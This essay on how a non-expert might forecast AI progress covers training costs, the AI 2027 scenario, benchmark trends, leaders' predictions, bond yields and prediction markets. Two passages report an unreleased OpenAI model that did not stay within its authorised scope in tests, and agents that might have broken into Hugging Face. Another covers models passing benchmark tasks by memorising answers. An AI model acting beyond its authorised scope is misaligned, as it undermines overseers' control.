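The best estimate of what a developer actually spent is Epoch AI's figure of $490 million for xAI's Grok 4, based on about 246 million H100 chip-hours at roughly $2 each. The figure is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague, but it would have to be 12 times too high for the superforecasters to be right. Their forecast for 2024 was already too low. GPT-4.5's training run cost about $390 million, 11 times that forecast, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for its chips, training time and hourly price.

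Cotra's $1 billion was too high by a factor of two, about as accurate as the top of Epoch AI's range. A plain trend line does better than either. Epoch AI later found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Starting from $60 million in 2023, that growth rate gives $346 million in 2025. However, nobody had this trend line in 2022, and the best-known trend at the time had recently failed.

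On this question, the argument from resources and incentives gave the better forecast. Those who expected more spending pointed to competition between rich companies with strong incentives to sell AI. But the forecasters had sensible reasons for caution. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, interest rates were rising, and research from DeepMind suggested that developers would run short of text before they could make good use of much larger models. One team wondered whether the earlier spending had just been researchers showing off.

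The low spending figures lead resource models to give much later dates. Cotra's model gives about 2090 with the superforecasters' median inputs. Epoch AI's model gives 2065 with superforecasters' inputs, 2052 with experts' inputs and 2036 with Epoch's own. Spending growth is the biggest cause of the difference in both models.

Yet the superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress. Their forecasts implied that the compute needed for image recognition would halve every 1.6 years, mainly because most teams extended the trend that Hernandez and Brown had measured. Their question was narrower than hers, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, a civil servant can't assume that a forecaster who is right about one input will be right about the next.

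### AI 2027's inputs and results

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is a more recent test. Its leading company trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 and builds data centres that can handle 10²⁸. The largest known run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that other measures of compute had mostly kept pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario's September 2026 revenue figure of $38 billion for the largest AI company proved too low, against about $65 billion at Anthropic, according to Todd.

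Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on everything they could measure was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, based on a preliminary analysis. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on how the predictions are combined. The original 65 per cent comes from averaging within categories first, while averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75 per cent and taking their median gives 84 per cent.

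Revenue beat the forecast, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, against a prediction of 85. AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario had assumed, which Lifland and Kokotajlo now attribute mainly to having overestimated the effect at the start. Someone who had known the revenue figures in advance would still have been too optimistic about programming. The forecast was weakest in predicting capability from resources, which is the step a non-expert is least able to check.

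### A line through Epoch's index

The rival method needs only a score, a growth rate and a calendar. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-5.2 Pro stood at 154.7 on its release on 11 December 2025. Two days earlier, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* had put recent growth at 15.5 points a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18. Using a round 15 points, the forecast for 3 September 2026, 266 days later, is:

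154.7 + 15 × (266 ÷ 365) = 165.6

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that day, scored 167. The prediction was off by 1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress. The score fell within the range of 164.2 to 167.8 implied by Epoch AI's interval. The slower rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, would have given 160.5.

This is a good forecast for something the civil servant could do in five minutes, but it is only one forecast over nine months. The record moves in jumps, so a check just before a major release can make the same line look too high. Epoch AI also re-estimates the index as new results come in, which can change the scores of old models, so a one-point difference between editions shouldn't count for much.

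The trend line also has an easier task than Cotra's, because it predicts the next value of a number that people already measure, while she tried to date an event decades away that nobody had seen. To get a date from the line for when a model could run a chemistry project, the civil servant would have to guess what ECI score that requires, much as Cotra guessed at her anchors. For short forecasts of things people already measure, though, the evidence favours the trend line. It was closer on training costs and on the ECI, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than it was.

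### Choosing between two trends

Choosing which past period to extend is the hard part. In the ECI example, taking the midpoint of the old and new trends, as Todd did in early 2025, gives 11.5 points a year and a forecast of 163, four points below the actual result.

In March 2025 Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer when they answer, and software that turns them into agents. By his account, all four have kept working so far. He could infer from this theory that progress would continue, but not which of the two rates to use. He also says he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

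His compromise was reasonable if he thought both trends equally likely, because the midpoint limits the error whichever turns out to be right. But it is a poor way to report the forecast, since someone who thinks the ECI will be near either 160.5 or 165.6 has little reason to expect 163. The civil servant would learn more from two forecasts with a probability for each, and she could update the probabilities when the next few models came out.

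### When a trend has to stop

Critics object that extrapolating a trend without a good account of its cause explains nothing. The physicist David Deutsch has compared it to saying that a wizard did it. Extrapolation can also give absurd results. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. If it grew 300-fold in each of the next two three-year periods, it would reach $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times the present output of the world economy.

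A resource model can at least show when a trend will run out of inputs. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. One team in the 2022 tournament noted that continuing this trend would mean a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. The trend had broken by 2021. Someone who knew no machine learning could have seen that it would have to break by comparing the trend line with company accounts.

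The same check applies to today's trends, starting with chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year, but growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at only 2.5-fold a year. Frontier training runs therefore need twice as large a share of the world's chips each year. The chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could in principle have completed Grok 4's training run in six days, so a 90-day run on all of them would be 15 times as large. If runs started at Grok 4's size and their share of OpenAI's chips doubled every year, they would reach that limit in about four years, or three if half the chips were serving customers. OpenAI could delay this by taking chips from others, as it has done so far, but not every laboratory can do that at once.

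Power looks like a tighter limit at any single site. Training Grok 4 used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to Epoch AI. The New Carlisle data centre could use six or seven times as much in 90 days. That leaves room for only a little over a year of growth at fivefold a year, unless developers use more efficient chips or spread a run across several sites. The largest data centre's computing capacity has also been growing more slowly than training compute, at about 3.3-fold a year.

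Money is probably a looser limit. If the cost of the largest run keeps rising 2.4-fold a year from $490 million in 2025, it will reach about $39 billion in 2030. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the whole research budget could be close to $400 billion in 2030. That is more than 1 per cent of the American economy, the limit Cotra set for a single run. Four technology companies together already planned to spend about 1 per cent in 2025, so a laboratory could conceivably obtain the money, but only if its customers or investors were willing to pay that much.

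The plain trend line has one advantage because capability does not depend on training compute alone. The ECI record has kept rising by about 14 points a year, even though no known training run since mid-2025 has been larger than Grok 4's. Developers may have hidden larger runs, or compensated for slower growth in one input with more of another, such as reinforcement learning. A trend line fitted to the results includes such substitutions automatically, whereas a forecaster has to add each one to a resource model by hand.

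The two methods can also be combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust their own extrapolation because they expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. The civil servant could make a similar adjustment to the ECI trend. If training compute slows from fivefold growth a year to the 2.5-fold growth in chips, while algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which is plausible but unproven, it would then gain about 10 points a year instead of 14, or about 31 points instead of 42 over her three years.

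## What do commercial incentives and insiders' statements tell an outsider?

A trend line fitted to an index of many benchmarks gives the civil servant one rate of progress for AI in general, but she wants to know about chemistry. Commercial incentives may help her estimate progress there, because AI laboratories put most effort into tasks that customers will pay for and that a computer can score. These incentives also affect what the laboratories' leaders say in public, which makes their predictions harder to trust.

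### Programming and mathematics first

Programming pays well and is easy to score. A computer can test a new program in seconds, which provides a reward signal for every attempt during reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which has many programmers among its customers, had annualised revenue of about $65 billion by September 2026.

Progress in mathematics suggests that how easily a task can be scored matters more than its commercial value. Few customers need research mathematics, but the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 to 94 per cent in less than two years. Among tasks that are easy to score, laboratories may then choose those with more commercial value. This may be why developers relied less than Kokotajlo had expected on games such as Diplomacy, which have clear winners but little commercial value.

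Self-driving cars have an enormous market, and anybody can recognise a crash. But a car can't learn by making a million mistakes on public roads, so attempts also need to be cheap and harmless. Chemistry is in between. A model can practise predicting a molecule's properties on a computer, but a real reaction may take days and use expensive materials. The civil servant should probably expect AI to plan experiments and analyse data well before it can run a whole project.

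This explanation is only moderately convincing because it fits a handful of cases that people chose after seeing the results. But it helps explain why high scores have changed the economy so little, since much paid work has no automatic test of whether it was done well. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania distinguishes predictions that AI will improve quickly, which he thinks have clearly been correct, from predictions that it will transform the world.

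Revenue is a useful check on benchmark scores because customers are spending their own money, but the headline figures need careful reading. "Annualised" revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's $65 billion implies about $5.4 billion a month, while the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026 averages $3.7 billion a month. Both figures can be right for a company growing this fast. Annualised growth rates exaggerate even more. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* puts Anthropic's growth at an annualised 8,400 per cent, which is roughly the result of tripling revenue in one quarter and assuming it will triple again in each of the next three. Companies also differ in whether they count the full price of sales through a cloud partner or only their own share.

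### Coding tests that stopped working

If good scores help sell models, laboratories have a reason to raise the scores as well as the underlying ability. Coding benchmarks show how a test can then fail to measure that ability accurately, even if nobody cheats.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults from public projects. A model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions didn't mention, and others checked for extra features that the instructions didn't ask for.

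That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every fair problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent, so the record of 80.9 per cent was already close to the limit. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast was 88 per cent, one of their few overestimates. The audit makes that error look less serious, because even a perfect programmer might not have scored that high.

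Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the problems, and all three could reproduce details of the original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test, slightly more than the rise in the record over the previous six months.

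OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but soon withdrew the advice. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249.

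Some broken tasks were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. By either count, a model that solved every fair task and passed every lenient one would score 75 to 77 per cent. The best model must therefore have passed several tasks with missing instructions or unreasonable tests, perhaps by guessing what the testers wanted or remembering the answer.

OpenAI blames SWE-bench Verified's flaws on the use of public material and the difficulty of writing good tests, not on commercial pressure. But commercial pressure can still contribute, because laboratories train on as much public code as they can to improve their products, and the benchmark's problems come from the same code. OpenAI also had an interest in retiring the benchmark because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. Its audits are still fairly credible because they include evidence against its own model and recommendation.

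### Five predictions by company leaders

Amodei's best-known prediction is also one of the easiest to check. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

Seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90 per cent prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code the company merged. The essay draws partly on private conversations with staff, so outsiders can't fully check it.

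The table adds four more predictions. They are well known, not a random sample.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result at the deadline | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | End of 2020 | Missed | A small service with safety monitors in the cars started in June 2025 |
| Amodei, August 2023: an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to a generally well-educated person in two or three years | August 2026 | Arguably right, but he set no test | – |
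| Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed | Still disputed, with no agreed test |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Mostly missed | Programmers adopted agents widely, with no large effect on total employment by October 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Missed, even at Anthropic | Anthropic reported more than 80 per cent in May 2026 and 90 per cent in September |

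Altman's prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce. By the end of the year, Newport was asking why it had not happened, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. For programming, however, Altman was at most a few months early. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

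One missed deadline is fairly weak evidence against a forecaster. Redwood Research read Amodei's prediction as about a 65 per cent chance of success within six months, and estimated that the miss should earn a sceptic a little over one bit of credit, where one bit means the miss was twice as probable on the sceptic's view as on Amodei's. Its stronger criticism is that Amodei did not clearly admit the miss. It recommends trusting precise figures in Anthropic's formal documents over his casual remarks, because the company has more checks on the content of those documents.

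### Deadlines and delays

People who have scored company leaders' predictions disagree about how accurate they were. Todd found the leaders only slightly too optimistic, and thinks that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by 4 September 2026 and marked only one as correct. Three of the five were by company leaders (Amodei on code, Altman on agents and Musk on superhuman AI), and all three had missed.

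The two verdicts are compatible because the Ledger scores by deadline and Todd scores roughly by delay. A simple measure of delay is:

slip = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

In his code prediction, Amodei expected a wait of at most six months. The actual wait was about 18 months, counting only code at Anthropic, so the slip is 3, at the top of Todd's range. Redwood Research had guessed nine to 15 months, which now looks slightly optimistic too.

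Very cautious forecasts look worse when scored by delay than when scored by deadline. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, the AI researchers who expected such a result around 2054 overestimated the wait by a factor of about 17, while Amodei underestimated the wait for what he predicted by a factor of 3. Scoring by deadline would count the researchers as right, because the solution came before 2054.

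Nobody can calculate the slip for a prediction until the predicted event happens. Musk predicted a million robotaxis within 20 months. Tesla took 74 months to launch even a small service, so the slip is at least 3.7 and still growing. Leaving out unfinished cases like this makes leaders look more accurate than they are. Repeated predictions can do the same. Musk promised full self-driving within about a year almost every year from 2015, so if it ever arrives, his last promise will look accurate despite the earlier misses.

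The Ledger has its own biases. It covers only five results, and it selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Its results also depend on the test it chooses. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, but that increase is weak evidence about whether AI reads scans better than they do. Todd also has an interest in his verdict, because critics accused him of believing company leaders' hype in his March 2025 article.

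The deadline matters most for a grant with a fixed end date. If Todd's range applies to the laboratory's three-year promise, the chemistry system will arrive in three to nine years, probably after the grant has ended. The range comes from the biggest companies' predictions over much shorter periods, so a smaller laboratory's delay could easily be larger.

A company's forecasts for investors can also be used to check its leader's public claims. In January 2025, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. At about that time, the press reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, less than half of Microsoft's revenue at the time. This seems low for a company about to build a machine that could do most jobs. But investors might not have believed a higher number, so the forecast does not necessarily reveal what OpenAI's leaders thought.

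### Altman and Musk against Marcus

Sometimes the civil servant has to choose between an insider and a critic. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their expertise, their interests and their track records.

Altman and Musk's claim that AI had reached the singularity is a good test of how much insiders' statements tell an outsider. Reaching the singularity usually means that machines have begun to improve themselves beyond human control. Marcus disputed the claim in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

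A novice can rarely check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman thinks she can notice if one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. He warns, though, that a quick, smooth answer may only show practice at debating. Marcus goes through several definitions of the singularity and argues that none fits the present. He says, for example, that people can still switch the systems off. He adds that, as far as he knows, none of the leaders has defined the term. The civil servant can check whether any of them has, but not so easily his claim that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have stopped its agents from breaking into the AI company Hugging Face.

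Several chief executives agreed with Altman, but Marcus thinks Altman was copying Musk. Goldman shows why copying matters. If Musk believes a claim and Altman then repeats it 80 per cent of the time whether it is true or false, the likelihood ratio for Altman's agreement is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so his agreement adds no evidence for the claim. It would add evidence only if he were less likely to repeat a false claim than a true one.

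An outsider can't settle the dispute by comparing credentials. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, while Altman and Musk run companies. LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, take the rapid arrival of superhuman AI much more seriously than he does.

Altman and Musk have a far larger financial interest than Marcus, although his reputation depends on being a critic. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to discount favourable claims from people with a financial interest, and also a reason to take notice when they say something against that interest.

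Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still check whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Musk has missed several deadlines, and Marcus's record is also poor. Todd recalls that in July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent success in mathematics, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

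A careful novice applying the criteria would, on balance, side with Marcus on the singularity, mainly because his opponents have more to gain and have not defined their claim. The novice would probably also have sided with him against Schmidt, because Schmidt invested in AI companies and most researchers expected such mathematics to be decades away. If the mathematical results hold up, that second judgement would have been wrong.

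*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether a novice can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts disagree. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans are more hopeful, arguing in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) that people can often judge experts using ordinary social knowledge, such as whether someone has a vested interest, contradicts himself or belongs to the relevant scientific community. They also describe local knowledge, and the civil servant has plenty of it if she has spent years watching which grant applicants keep their promises.

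Collins and Evans think an outsider can go further by spending a long time talking to specialists. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any physics. He and a specialist answered the same written questions, and nine physicists tried to identify the specialist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins. Kokotajlo may be better described as someone who learned in this way than as an "expert" or a "non-expert", but few officials have years to spend talking to specialists.

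### Announced and built

A laboratory's actions can also reveal what it believes. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, discusses costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its promise. The brief is mainly about how governments and companies reveal their intentions to one another, but its four types of cost also apply to data centres.

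| Type of cost | How it works | Example for a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise makes backing down embarrassing | Announcing a data centre |
| Sunk cost | The sender pays at the start | Building it |
| Instalment cost | The sender keeps paying later | Signing a ten-year contract for chips |
| Reducible cost | The sender pays at the start but can recover some of it | Building a data centre that other companies could rent |

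A laboratory that doubts its own method can make an announcement almost as easily as a confident one, but it would be much less willing to spend billions of dollars building data centres. Building is weaker evidence of confidence if the owner can recover the money. SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic, for example, so building them does not require much faith in its own Grok models.

Even strong evidence that a laboratory's leaders believe in their method may hardly change a forecast of whether it will work. Suppose the civil servant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leaders believe in it, and that the method works 35 per cent of the time when leaders believe in it and 25 per cent when they don't. Her forecast of success is then 30 per cent. If believers are six times as likely as non-believers to build a data centre, seeing one raises her confidence in the leaders' belief to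 86 per cent but her forecast of success only to 34 per cent. The data centre would be excellent evidence that the method will work if insiders were rarely wrong about their own methods, but in this example their belief is a weak guide.

Meta was certainly sincere about the metaverse, its plan for people to work and socialise in virtual reality. It renamed itself after the metaverse in 2021, and the division responsible has since lost more than $60 billion. However, few people use the metaverse to work or socialise.

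The civil servant could also set up a costly signal herself by offering the laboratory a choice between £1 million now and £2.5 million if an independent group confirms within three years that the system works. Ignoring interest, the second offer is worth more only to a laboratory that believes its chance of confirmation is above 40 per cent. A laboratory that urgently needs cash might take the £1 million anyway, so taking it would be weaker evidence of doubt than choosing the second offer would be of confidence.

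### Chips bought with the seller's money

Funding from a supplier is harder to interpret than funding from an ordinary investor. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. The change also shows why an announced investment deserves less weight than a completed one.

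Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the company's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip company's accounts show $10 billion of sales, and the laboratory appears to have raised $10 billion from a well-informed investor. But the shares may have cost the chip company only $3 billion, so it can expect to profit even if it thinks they are worth $5 billion.

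This reasoning depends on whether the chip company could have sold the chips to someone else. During a shortage, other customers would have paid $10 billion for them, so the investment costs the company the full $10 billion and shows much more confidence. If demand is weak, the company may be lending money to its customers mainly to keep its sales up.

Either way, the laboratory gets the chips and can use them to train models. The main danger is counting the same money three times, as an investment, a sale and a sign of customer demand. If customers eventually pay too little, the laboratory, its supplier and their investors could have to cut spending at the same time, and a forecast that treated them as independent would be badly wrong.

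### Models the public can't use

Laboratories normally have a commercial incentive to release their best models quickly, but other considerations can override it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

Calling a model too dangerous to release can also be good advertising. Some critics suspected this in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse. It released the model nine months later. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so withholding GPT-2 lost it no sales. By 2026 it was competing for billions of dollars in revenue, and withholding a finished model meant forgoing sales, which made it a much stronger sign that OpenAI thought something was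 wrong.

Laboratories withhold some models, so the public record is a poor measure of what they can already do. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim was also unreleased. Anyone judging OpenAI by the models on sale would have missed its most surprising result of the year. An outsider may not learn until much later when a capability first existed. The civil servant should therefore forecast the release of a system, and allow for the chance that a laboratory builds it but does not release it.

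## Can a non-expert borrow a forecast from markets, crowds or AI systems?

The civil servant can't see what laboratories have built and not released, but some investors may know more than she does. If they trade on what they know, prices should reflect it, and she could infer a forecast from those prices without judging any technical claim. She could also copy a date from the crowd forecast on Metaculus, or ask an AI system for a probability.

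### Saving for a rich future

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. They considered two extreme outcomes, one in which AI raises economic growth to at least 30 per cent a year and one in which it kills everybody. People who expect to be rich in 20 years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to compete for fewer savings, so interest rates rise. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

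r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is yearly consumption growth, ρ is how impatient people are, and σ is how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. A risk of extinction raises ρ, as extra impatience would. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, growth of 1 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent, while growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

Data from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys in 89 countries support the link between expected growth and long-term real interest rates, though expected growth was nowhere near 30 per cent in any of those countries. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

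The argument works best against people who are nearly certain. Suppose growth will be 1 per cent a year for 20 years, after which it either stays there or jumps to 30 per cent. With the same values of ρ and σ, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be:

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

Even a 50 per cent chance adds only about 2 points, because savings matter most to people in the futures where they are still poor, and those futures largely determine the bond's price. A 10 per cent chance would be very hard to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

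### Reading the rates of 2026

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 per cent. He called this the highest in 20 or 25 years, but still within historical norms and far below what it would be if markets priced in San Francisco's beliefs about AI. By 23 November the rate had risen to 3.19 per cent, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. The 10-year real rate was 2.78 per cent, about a percentage point higher than a year before but below the 4.41 per cent it reached in January 2000.

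With the bond yielding 3.19 per cent, the simple model gives a 32 per cent chance of explosive growth if the ordinary rate without AI is 2 per cent, but only a 6 per cent chance if that rate is 3 per cent. Nobody knows the ordinary rate to within a percentage point, so the civil servant can't get a useful probability this way.

She would also have to know why rates rose. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) points instead to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Borrowing to build data centres pushes up interest rates whether or not the data centres produce anything remarkable.

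The bank ING has tried to separate these causes. It attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70 per cent of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity and growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. By ING's estimate, then, about a seventh of the rise reflects a forecast of what AI will do for the economy.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that AI matters even that much. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields hardly moved, so he blames government deficits. But yields fell during a sell-off in October, when investors moved from AI shares into government bonds, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). Neither episode isolates investors' expectations of growth, because investors may buy government bonds for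 safety without changing their minds about AI.

### Bond yields when new models come out

If good news about AI makes people expect faster growth, bond yields should rise when it arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around major model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

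Bond yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier. Yields changed little around the 13 releases after which it moved later.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could be luck by repeating the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For the 17 encouraging releases, and a window of 15 trading days on either side, a result as extreme as theirs would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, even after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. In a different test, which shifts the whole series of yields backwards and forwards in time, the figure is 3 per cent. With a 30-day window the results are weaker, and the two figures rise to 4 and 12 per cent.

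The windows also overlap heavily. Sixteen of the release dates fell in 2025, so with 30 days on either side, an average trading day that year belonged to about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects, but it assumes that every release has the same effect. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, and that when these releases are included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

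Even if the fall is real, its meaning is unclear. In the standard model, it would mean that an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It seems odd for investors to draw either conclusion from an AI model that was better than they expected.

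Other economists have proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields. If AI makes the government richer through taxes, its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower return. Or the gains may go mainly to people who own shares, while everyone else expects to be poorer and wants something safe to hold. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that the usual explanation for the falling yields, that investors expect less growth, may be incomplete.

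Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one model in which expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates and another in which AI lowers them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when transformative AI arrives will control more of the AI labour. Competition to build up wealth beforehand could push one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

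Chow and colleagues had already noted some exceptions to their argument. If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds 30 years of life, people might save more to afford them. Very uncertain or very unequal growth could also keep rates down.

I think the most serious problem for the interest-rate method is that economists disagree about whether the prospect of transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. A noisy measure can still be useful if everybody agrees which direction it should move. Without that agreement, a low rate is only weak evidence that AI will develop slowly.

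### What a share price adds up

A share price concerns a particular company, so it seems closer to the civil servant's question, but it combines the probability of success with the profit from success, and investors may disagree about both. One investor might think a laboratory has a 40 per cent chance of being worth $1 trillion by selling ordinary programming assistants. Another might think it has a 2 per cent chance of building a machine worth $20 trillion. If both assume the company will otherwise be worth nothing, they both value it at $400 billion, although neither thinks it will probably build the machine.

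A company's share price can also fall when the technology succeeds. If five laboratories automate chemistry in the same year and compete on price, universities may get most of the benefit and shareholders very little. And if fast growth raises interest rates, as Chow and colleagues expect, distant profits are worth less today. A profit of $100 billion in 20 years is worth about $38 billion today at an interest rate of 5 per cent, but only $10 billion at 12 per cent. Chow and colleagues therefore consider shares a much more ambiguous signal than interest rates. Shareholders would also not benefit if AI caused human extinction.

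Share prices respond to a lot of news that is unrelated to whether a method works. Brooks links the November 2026 sell-off to worries about regulation and data-centre permits. Being refused planning permission for a data centre doesn't make a laboratory's method any worse, although it may leave the laboratory with less compute for trying it.

Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis on shares and found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved much differently around model releases than at other times. Investors may have paid attention to the models but already expected them, or good news for one laboratory may have been bad news for another. Either way, a civil servant watching Nvidia's share price would have learned little about which releases were impressive.

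### Betting on the best model

Prediction markets avoid some of this confusion because each contract covers a single question. A typical contract pays $1 if a named company has the best AI model on a given date and nothing otherwise, so a price of 35 cents suggests a chance of roughly 35 per cent. Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges, has usually settled its monthly contracts by the top score on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers.

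Traders are therefore forecasting which model people will like best in short comparisons. That may not be the best model at chemistry, and the result can depend on details such as whether Arena adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers. The release date matters just as much, because a trader who knows that a release will slip from the 30th to the 2nd of the next month can make money without knowing anything about the model's quality.

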